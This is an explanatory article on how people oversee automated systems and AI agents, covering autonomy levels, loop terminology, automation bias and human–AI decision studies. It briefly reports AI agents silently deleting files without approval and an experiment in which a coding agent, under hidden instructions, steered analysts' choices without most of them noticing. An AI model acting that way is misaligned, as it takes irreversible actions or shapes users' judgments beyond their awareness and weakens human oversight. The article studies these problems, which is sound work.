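# Assistance and Autonomy in the Human Control of Automated Systems

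## Assistance, supervised autonomy and full autonomy

The human control of automated systems concerns how people and machines share the tasks of working out what to do, doing it, and stepping in when something goes wrong. A satellite navigation unit suggests a turn, and the driver decides whether to take it. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course while the pilots watch the instruments, ready to take the controls. An airbag opens before anyone in the car could intervene.

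These arrangements differ in who starts the action and who can prevent or end it. In *assistance*, the machine informs or advises, and a person takes the action. In *supervised autonomy*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In *full autonomy*, the machine also acts by itself, but nobody is in a position to intervene in time, even if an off switch exists. *Approval* is a common arrangement between assistance and supervised autonomy, in which the machine prepares the action but carries it out only after a person agrees. The *overseer* is the person responsible for approving the machine's actions, watching it or stopping it.

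Much of this vocabulary is decades old, and it is now applied to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the term. OpenAI's definition emphasises that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasises that a language model directs its own process and choice of tools. A user could not tell from either definition whether an agent will wait for permission before it acts. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

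### The shared-drive example

Suppose a company's shared drive is nearly full, and an office manager tells an AI agent to free some space. The agent could do this in four ways. It could list files that look unneeded and leave the manager to delete them. It could ask for the manager's approval before deleting each file. It could delete files without asking while the manager watches and can stop it. Or it could delete files overnight, with nobody watching, and leave a log for the manager to read in the morning.

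Deletion is a fair test because mistakes can do serious harm. A folder that nobody has opened for six years may hold the only copy of a signed contract. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists deleting files, sending emails and making purchases as irreversible actions for which an agent should always get approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, include silently editing or deleting files among the risks of agents.

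The manager starts the job in all four cases, so "who starts the action?" has to refer to each deletion. Imagining that the manager goes to lunch is a quick way to find the answer. If the agent only lists files or asks about them, it deletes nothing while the manager is away. If the agent was deleting files under supervision, it continues with nobody watching, and supervised autonomy has become full autonomy without anyone changing a setting.

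Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their classification on this difference. They call a person a gate if the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution, and a switch if the process would run anyway but the person can redirect it. Approval makes the manager a gate. A *veto window*, a fixed time in which a person can block an announced action before it happens automatically, makes the manager a switch. The two can look almost alike on a screen, but if the manager does not respond, the file stays when approval is required and is removed when there is only a veto window.

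### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation often describe the same arrangements by a person's place relative to a "loop", a term from control engineering. A thermostat works in a loop, measuring the temperature, turning the heating on or off, and measuring again. A helmsman who checks the compass, turns the wheel, and checks the compass again is literally in the loop.

Work with remote-controlled arms gave engineers a reason to relieve the operator of continuous manual control while keeping them in charge. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* traces the history from mechanical arms that let operators handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell to arms on undersea vehicles that did the work of divers. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown the problems caused by delay when operating at a distance, and the lunar spacecraft Surveyor soon ran into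 them on a real mission. An operator who sees each movement late has to move, wait and look before moving again. To get around this, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed *supervisory control* in 1967, in which the person sends goals and instructions and a computer at the far end makes the fast corrections. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the approach for undersea vehicles, and numbered scales of automation grew out of the same research.

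Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, applied the term "supervisory control" to aircraft, ships, power plants and factory robots. They compared the person in charge to a supervisor of staff, who gives general directions and receives summaries of their work. Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" while the doors are closing automatically. They divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning for the next time. A manager who watches the agent clear the shared drive does all five. When the agent runs overnight, the manager can still plan and instruct beforehand and learn afterwards, but nobody monitors or intervenes while it deletes the files.

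The three loop labels became standard in arguments about weapons. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set them out by what the machine does and what the person can do about it:

- A human is *in the loop* when the machine performs a function for a time, then stops and waits for human input before it continues.
- A human is *on the loop* when the machine can perform the whole function by itself but a person monitors it and can intervene.
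- A human is *out of the loop* when the machine performs the function by itself and people are unable to intervene.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines the same three terms more loosely and adds "off the loop" as another name for "out of the loop". On the shared drive, the terms correspond as follows.

| What the agent does | Who starts each deletion | Who can prevent or end it | Arrangement | Loop label |
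|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists files for a person to delete | The person | The person, by leaving a file alone | Assistance | In the loop |
| Asks before each deletion | The agent, once the person agrees | The person, by refusing | Approval | In the loop |
| Deletes while someone watches | The agent | The person watching, by stopping it in time | Supervised autonomy | On the loop |
| Deletes overnight, unattended | The agent | Nobody in time | Full autonomy | Out of the loop |

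"In the loop" therefore covers two different jobs, and some writers give them separate names. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), which draws on work by Natarajan and colleagues, uses "AI-in-the-loop" for systems that advise a person who decides, and "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI drives the process and people come in at selected points. Baum and Laux complain that computer scientists use "human-in-the-loop" both for someone who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring algorithm. Under Baum and Laux's own test, that manager is on the loop.

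Their use of "on the loop" is also broad and includes a person who reads the log the next day and changes the settings for future runs. This person influences later runs but acts too late to affect last night's files, so the overnight run still counts as full autonomy.

Several of these meanings apply to AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person must prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses help train the model. Someone who clicks "yes" to an agent's request may be doing all three at once. Readers who see the phrase in a product description may want to ask what the machine does if the human does nothing.

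The labels also need to refer to a specific task. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a toaster and a landmine both work with humans out of the loop once someone has activated them, and that one is more dangerous because of what it does. In their example of a self-driving car, the car may handle the whole journey while a person still chooses the destination. Baum and Laux describe a car in which the driver's role varies by task: it changes lanes only after the driver confirms, reroutes around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for the driver to intervene.

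Software makes such mixtures easy to build. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats an agent's autonomy as a setting operators can adjust for each task and tool. The company with the full drive could let its agent delete temporary files on its own but require approval for anything in the accounts folder.

### Autonomy, capability and agency

How independently a machine operates is separate from how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines an agent's *level of autonomy* as the extent to which its developers intend it to operate without the user's involvement, and treats this as a design decision that developers can make whatever the agent's capability. A highly capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. A simple thermostat, by contrast, runs the heating in an empty house without supervision.

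*Agency* is distinct from autonomy. In the practical sense, it is the range of actions a system can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Feng and colleagues define it more philosophically, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, but in their examples an agent's tools limit its agency. One of their agents can use only a calculator. It runs continuously in the background and works through large numbers of sums without user supervision, so it has high autonomy and low agency. Another has many tools and deliberately asks for the user's feedback as it works, so it has more agency and less autonomy.

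In the shared drive example, capability, agency and autonomy can each change without the others. Capability rises if the company installs a better model that is less likely to mistake a contract for clutter. Agency rises if the company lets an agent that could only read the drive delete files from it. Autonomy rises if someone switches off the confirmation prompt, even though the agent is no more capable and has access to the same files.

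Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, draw autonomy and agency as two axes of a chart. An agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal page has high autonomy but is limited to reading. An agent that can update official records or send formal notices, but only when an official triggers each step, has high agency but low autonomy. They also argue that, in practice, designers cannot set the two independently. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so the agent's permissions may have to shrink to what it can handle reliably.

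Safin and Balta treat whether anyone can undo an action as a question of agency. The manager's approval determines whether the agent deletes the contract, but recovering the contract afterwards depends on whether the company kept a backup.

### Authority to stop and ability to stop

The manager may have full authority to stop the agent but still be unable to do so, because stopping it also takes information that shows something is going wrong, enough time to react, and a control that works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists authority separately from the overseer's skill and understanding of the situation, and treats the existence of a usable intervention at that moment as a further question. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024) requires an effective overseer to have causal power, access to the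 relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. On this view, someone unwilling to make the effort is not an effective overseer, even with a good stop button.

The first thing a supervisor lacks is often information. If the screen shows only a stream of file names such as "final_v2", the manager cannot tell the contract from the drafts. Sheridan and Hennessy observed in 1984 that a supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once. They wanted the system to provide only the information needed for a particular decision, in the most understandable form, and to alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention.

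Even a well-informed overseer can be too slow to prevent harm. If the agent deletes ten files a second and the manager needs six seconds to notice a wrong deletion and reach the stop button, the agent will delete sixty more files in that time. Defensive weapons pose the same problem with higher stakes. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing systems able to fire on incoming missiles or rockets under human supervision. The supervisors may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement, though they can shut the system down afterwards.

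A person may be able to stop a series of actions without being able to prevent each one, so the same system can be under supervised autonomy as a whole but fully autonomous in its individual actions. The manager can stop the run of deletions, so the run is under supervised autonomy. But the agent deletes a file every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to save a particular file, so it is fully autonomous in deleting each one.

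Critics of autonomous weapons have also distinguished full from supervised autonomy by the human's ability to intervene. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) uses "fully autonomous weapon" both for weapons with a human out of the loop and for those with a human nominally on the loop whose supervision is too limited to make a real difference. A person can also be able to intervene without having the authority to do so. For example, a colleague passing the manager's desk may see the contracts folder disappearing and know which button to press, but have no authority to press it.

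An off switch alone does not make a system supervised. The most autonomous agent that Feng and colleagues describe has an emergency switch that shuts off all its activity, but they still call it fully autonomous because the user has no other way to change its course. The manager may have such a switch on a phone, but it will not protect the contracts if the manager is asleep when the agent reaches their folder.

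## Scales that grade automation, and what they leave out

Since the 1970s, engineers have used numbered scales to grade how people and machines share work, so that a designer, buyer or regulator can refer to an arrangement by a single number. The best-known scales cover remote-controlled vehicles, cars and, more recently, AI agents. These scales grade different things, so a "level 5" system may wait for a person's consent or need no person at all, depending on the scale.

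### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank published their scale in 1978 as part of their work on undersea vehicles. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) recount in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the two engineers thought a completely autonomous vehicle was beyond the technology of the time. Intermediate levels offered some of the benefits of autonomy without full autonomy. Later writers usually shorten the scale, and the table below applies the shortened form to the shared drive.

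| Level | What the computer does | On the shared drive | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The manager searches the folders alone | No automation |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The agent lists every file it could delete | Assistance |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent lists twenty likely files | Assistance |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The agent recommends deleting one file | Assistance |
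| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The agent deletes the file after the manager clicks "yes" | Approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time to veto, then acts | The agent announces the deletion and waits a minute | Supervised autonomy, with a veto window |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent deletes the file and sends a message | Full autonomy for that file |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The agent keeps a log that the manager can open | Full autonomy for that file |
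| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The agent reports only the deletions it rates as important | Full autonomy for that file |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The agent deletes the file whatever the manager does | Full autonomy for that file |

Up to level 4, a file stays on the drive unless the manager deletes it. At level 5, the system deletes the file if the manager approves. At level 6, it deletes the file unless the manager vetoes the deletion within a limited time. At level 7, it deletes the file and tells the manager only afterward.

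The other steps are smaller. Levels 2 to 4 differ only in the number of options, and levels 7 to 9 differ in what the manager finds out afterwards. The latter difference can still matter a great deal, because nobody will restore a deleted contract from the backup if they don't know it is gone.

The shortened list omits much of the original, which filled three pages. Sheridan and Verplank listed the person's and the computer's functions in separate columns joined by arrows. The functions were requesting options, finding them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and reporting it. At level 6 of the original, the computer informed the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the shortened version mentions only a "restricted time to veto". A ten-second warning about the contract would satisfy the shortened wording but would hardly satisfy the original. Johnson and colleagues noticed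 that the functions did not include stopping, although level 6 depends on it.

The scale's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Deleting one file is such a step, but clearing the drive takes thousands of them. Grading each deletion at level 7 therefore does not show whether anyone can stop the whole run.

### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Each can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. They proposed choosing the levels mainly by their effects on human performance, and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

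On the shared drive, the four functions might receive these grades:

| Function | The agent lists files | The agent asks before each deletion | The agent deletes without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information: reading names, sizes and dates | High | High | High |
| Analysing it: judging which files look unneeded | High | High | High |
| Deciding: choosing which files to delete | Low, because the manager chooses from the list | Medium, because the manager can refuse | High |
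| Acting: removing the files | None | High, once the manager agrees | High |

The first two rows are the same in every column. Even a manager who deletes each file by hand relies on the agent's reading of the drive. Suppose the agent misreads the dates and concludes that nobody has opened the contract for six years, when the finance team opened it last week. The contract will look abandoned to the manager too. Johnson and colleagues raise this problem about the earlier scale. They argue that whoever finds the options can filter them, even though finding options seems less important than choosing between them, and that the person choosing may have no other way to know what was available.

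The last column covers both a run that the manager watches and one that takes place unattended overnight. The agent does the same work in both, so the four grades cannot separate supervised from full autonomy, which differ in whether the manager is watching.

### The driving levels

The most widely used scale for cars is J3016, a standard from the engineering organisation SAE International. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, adopted J3016's levels as its own, according to *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020). The levels are easiest to understand by asking who controls the car, who watches the road, and who is the fallback if the automation cannot continue.

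| Level and name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | The driver | The driver | The driver |
| 1: Driver assistance | The driver and the car, which handles either steering or speed | The driver | The driver |
| 2: Partial driving automation | The car | The driver | The driver |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | The car, in limited conditions | The car | The driver, when the car asks |
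| 4: High driving automation | The car, in limited conditions | The car | The car |
| 5: Full driving automation | The car, wherever a person could drive | The car | The car |

At Level 2, which is supervised autonomy, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch and intervene whenever safety requires it. Level 3 is harder to classify. Inagaki and Sheridan (2018), in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, describe a car that performs the complete driving task within a limited domain. Nobody has to watch the road, so the car is in effect fully autonomous until it signals for a driver to take over. Its safety may then depend on how well the driver does so.

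Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that the SAE scale excludes automated emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both affect how the car moves. Such systems do not raise a car's SAE level, however independently they act.

SAE's levels are also "assigned, rather than measured", in the standard's words. They reflect what the manufacturer intends a feature to do, and one car can have features at several levels. A level 2 label therefore means that the driver is supposed to watch the road, but it doesn't show whether drivers do.

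### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang grades the user's role instead of listing the machine's functions. Their own example is an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI. On the shared drive, the five roles would look like this:

- **Operator (level 1).** The manager plans the clean-up and does most of it, and the agent helps on request. It may suggest deletions but does not carry them out without approval.
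- **Collaborator (level 2).** The manager and the agent agree a plan and divide the folders between them. The manager can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent leads and asks for what the manager knows, such as which projects have finished. The manager can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over the work directly.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password, or reaches a consequential action that requires permission.
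- **Observer (level 5).** The agent makes every decision and gets round obstacles by itself. The manager can read its log and use an emergency off switch.

The approver sits near the top of this scale, while approval is only halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's. The difference is how often the agent asks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's approver may see one request in an afternoon, perhaps when the agent reaches the accounts folder. An agent that seeks permission for every suggested deletion behaves more like their level 1. A product advertised as having "human approval" could therefore fit either end of their scale. They also ask how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

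The scales also differ on whether a system that someone can stop is fully autonomous. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's highest level still includes an off switch. Lassiter and Bent describe another scale for AI agents, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which adapts the SAE levels and reserves the top one for systems under no human oversight or control. On that scale, the switch alone would keep the drive agent off the top level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risks of a company's own agents, adopts Feng, McDonald and Zhang's levels but describes the observer as able only to monitor. It leaves out the emergency switch, although a company assessing an agent would surely want to know whether it had one.

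To measure these levels, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding more user involvement in each round until it succeeds. An agent that passes alone receives level 5. But the test mostly measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its capability. A very capable drive agent could pass alone even if its developers had built it to ask before every deletion. A company that wants to know how the agent will behave in use would also need the test to record when the agent asks.

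A low level can also be a poor guide to risk. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, uses levels from 0 to 5, and an agent reaches level 3 only if it can decide when to hand control back to a person. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent emails, ran computer commands and managed files by themselves, but the study put them at level 2 because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. On this scale, a drive agent that wipes the contracts folder without asking ranks below one that asks first, so the higher-level agent is the safer of the two.

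### One number for many tasks

A company might describe its drive agent as "level 7" without making clear whether this applies to temporary files, the accounts folder or both. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) argued that Sheridan's levels grade only authority, meaning how far a machine can proceed without permission. Miller added two dimensions, the breadth of the task and the resources available for it. A traveller who tells an assistant "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" delegates a broader task than one who specifies the website and a non-stop flight. An assistant who can spend $5,000 has more freedom than one who must ask before spending over $100. The resource dimension overlaps with what writers on AI agents call agency.

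Authority can also vary within one job. In Miller's example, a person sends an uncrewed aircraft to photograph a target. The software might need approval to launch the aircraft, have full authority over the flight to the target, and only recommend how to take the photograph. An average of these levels would not describe any part of the mission.

Whether a machine counts as fully autonomous also depends on the size of the task, and almost any machine qualifies if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues give the example of driverless vehicles in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The vehicles were fully autonomous on the course but could not have gone to a shop for groceries. Some failed to finish the course but could follow an empty road unaided, so they were fully autonomous at that smaller task.

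Some practitioners tried levels of automation and gave them up. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation report on several airlines that started with rigid levels for their pilots. The airlines found that pilots could combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that did not fit a sequence of levels, so they told pilots to choose whatever combination suited the situation. They also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone had found levels useful and nobody said yes. These are anecdotes from two industries, but they come from people who had tried to use the scales.

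Giving each task its own level would answer much of this objection. The record would be longer than a single number, but more useful to the manager.

### Joint work and human control

A separate level for each folder would still leave out how the agent and the manager work together. Johnson and colleagues distinguish *self-sufficiency*, the ability to operate without help, from *self-directedness*, freedom from outside control. They consider a machine at about level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which suggests medium autonomy. That level leaves out that the machine can do all the work, so it is fully self-sufficient, but works entirely under a person's direction, so it has no self-directedness.

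Johnson and colleagues suggest that designers list what each party needs from the other. The drive agent may need the manager to say which projects have ended, and the manager may need the agent to flag the only copy of a file. Some needs are strict, such as approval before a deletion. Others are optional but helpful, such as a warning that the job is running late. Johnson and colleagues believe that optional support separates great teams from good ones, though they base this on observation, not an experiment. A warning that a file is the only copy could save the contract without changing the agent's level of automation.

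Canellas and Haga argue that neglecting joint work can be fatal. Walter Huang died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a motorway barrier in California, and Tesla responded that the crash could only have happened if he was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga reply that level 2 gives the car every task the technology can handle and leaves the driver with the rest. The driver must monitor constantly, although researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot do this for long. The driver must also judge when the automation is suitable and take over immediately when it is not. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to someone whose teammate has all the instructions, but who must finish the job without warning and take the blame if it fails.

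SAE defends its standard as a classification that "imposes no requirements". This is partly fair, since a different level would not have made monitoring any easier for Huang. But the levels also affect regulation. According to Canellas and Haga, level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation, and manufacturers assign the levels according to their own design intent. A manufacturer could therefore avoid formal regulation in those states by leaving the driver to monitor the system, a task people do badly.

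Shneiderman (2020) argues that more automation need not mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. On the shared drive, an agent could examine a million files in minutes, group the duplicates and prepare a complete plan. The manager could preview the plan, exclude any folder and restore anything deleted in the past month. The manager would have both more automation and more control than when working through the files unaided.

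Some trade-offs remain. For any one deletion, the agent either waits for the manager or goes ahead. Sheridan and Verplank's scale covers that single step, whereas Shneiderman considers the whole system, including what people can see beforehand and undo afterwards. The two are compatible as long as people use the scale's ten levels to judge only that step.

### Whether levels predict performance

Sheridan has accepted much of the criticism. He remarked that people took the levels more seriously than he and Verplank had expected. Canellas and Haga report that in 2018 he explained that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation", and cited the driving categories as an example of levels that do not suit their context. But organisations still attach requirements to levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* calls for more rigorous governance as an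 agent's level rises.

Such uses would have firmer support if a system's level predicted how well people perform with it. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend evidence that it does. Their earlier analysis combined 18 experiments and ranked the systems in each by degree of automation, which is higher when a system's level is higher or when it automates the later functions, deciding and acting. More automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with poorer awareness of the situation and worse performance when the automation failed. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely when machines moved from analysing information to selecting actions, which is close to the line between assistance and approval.

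Kaber, another specialist in human-automation interaction, reopened the question in 2018. He acknowledged that individual experiments gave conflicting results but wanted to improve the levels rather than abandon them. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) called for more detailed frameworks based on how people respond to different levels. Kaber had used the SAE scale to show how this might work. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) likewise argued that adjusting the model could answer some of Kaber's concerns.

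Kaber defended levels of automation as handy and as the best that researchers could offer designers until something replaced them. Jamieson and Skraaning asked how handy a model could be if it predicted poorly, and saw no reason to keep a faulty idea just because no substitute was ready. They also found that only four of the 18 experiments included participants other than students. More automation went with better routine performance in the study of airline pilots and worse performance in the study of military staff, while the other two studies showed no relationship. Four small and very different studies cannot show that the effect is absent from real work, but they give designers of cockpits or control rooms little to rely on.

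Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack effect in a nuclear power plant simulator, with expert operators and realistic tasks. The operators used a computerised system that supported test procedures, with one manual version and three degrees of automation. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), the researchers reported that they found no support for the effect, and that by their measure the operators' awareness improved with more automation.

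Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. A valve in the simulated plant stuck, but the computerised support kept working, and good support may well help operators deal with a stuck valve. On the shared drive, this would be like testing whether the agent helps the manager cope with a broken disk, rather than how the manager copes when the agent makes an error, such as misreading the dates on the files.

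They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare that with performance when the automation failed. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values. They added that the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance. The objection about the valve is the most damaging, because a larger study with the same design would have the same flaw. But it does not supply the missing evidence from experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

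Researchers still use the idea. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* starts from the view that people are more likely to struggle to resume a task when a higher degree of automation fails, and cites the disputed analysis of 18 experiments in support.

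## Machines that advise while a person acts

In assistance the person takes every action, but the machine has often already done part of the deciding by selecting what the person sees, putting it in order and recommending an answer.

When the agent lists files on the shared drive, the manager may never learn which ones it left out. If the agent puts the largest files first and the manager has only ten minutes, the files at the bottom will stay on the drive whatever they are. If the agent also labels a file "safe to delete", the manager starts from that answer instead of asking what the file is. Mitchell and colleagues call this *anchoring bias*, the tendency to agree more often with an AI system's decision when people see it before forming their own.

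The manager still decides, but accepting the recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it for a good reason means opening the file, reading it and perhaps ringing the finance team.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. It leads to two kinds of error. An *error of commission* is following wrong advice, as when the manager deletes the signed contract because the agent listed it. An *error of omission* is missing something that the machine did not flag. If the agent usually warns when a file is the only copy, the manager may stop checking for other copies and miss an only copy that the agent failed to flag.

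Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right.

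The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while those without it missed only 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although the correct information was on their screen. They made these errors despite a general distrust of the aid. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, notes that they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

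Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Their gains on routine events outweighed their losses when the aid failed. The aid is therefore worth using if all errors are equally serious, but not if its few failures include something like an engine fire.

Students in a laboratory have little reason to be careful, so results from pilots are more worrying. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

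### When a person and a machine do better together

The students' aid was right for 88 of the 100 events, so with its help they scored almost exactly what it would have scored alone. A company might hope for more, since a person and a machine could catch each other's mistakes.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results apply directly to assistance.

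On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Although the advice helped people, it would usually have been better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

The average hides a reversal. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One team of researchers, Cabrera and colleagues, found both patterns with the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI:

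| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's advice on it. For example, people who are bad at spotting fake reviews are also bad at noticing when the AI classifies a review incorrectly.

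The kind of task also mattered. People and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone when they chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), as the manager does with the list of files. They did better on average when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). That gain could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

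These experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier. If the pattern holds, better AI will help a person and an AI working together do better than they do now, but on more tasks the pair will do worse than the AI would alone. Even then, a company may want a person to decide because of legal responsibility or values that the experiments, which scored only performance on a set task, did not measure.

People can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that read X-rays better than two-thirds of the radiologists taking part. Giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their average performance, partly because they often overrode its confident predictions.

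Later research suggests that people may be able to learn when to rely on advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind the meta-analysis and found that most did not tell participants how their decisions had turned out. Those that did tended to show better combined results. Explaining the AI's advice was associated with gains when participants received this feedback and with losses when they did not. These comparisons are between different experiments, so the feedback may not be the cause. Feedback would also be hard to provide on the shared drive, because nobody may look for the contract for another six years.

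Another approach is to combine judgements that people and machines make separately. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. This benefit would shrink if the doctors saw the AI's answer first and copied its mistakes.

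### Advice on questions without a right answer

Errors can be counted only when there is a right answer. Much professional work involves choosing between defensible options, and a machine can determine which one a person chooses without anyone making a mistake. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment on such choices. Fifty professional analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to work out whether an advice service run by a fictional farming cooperative had raised productivity. They then recommended either expanding the service or ending it.

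The analysts had to make four technical decisions, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical method to use. For each one, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its option and to switch if the data clearly supported the other one. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

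The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper on the experiment, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

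The direct effect on that final recommendation was weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend what the agent favoured, a difference that could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

The experiment cannot show whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it, which would be easier with no real farm at stake. According to KIberblick, the researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 analysts had started. Even with these limitations, the effect is too large to dismiss easily.

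An analyst who refused the agent's help might well have taken longer and reached a worse answer. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, states that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

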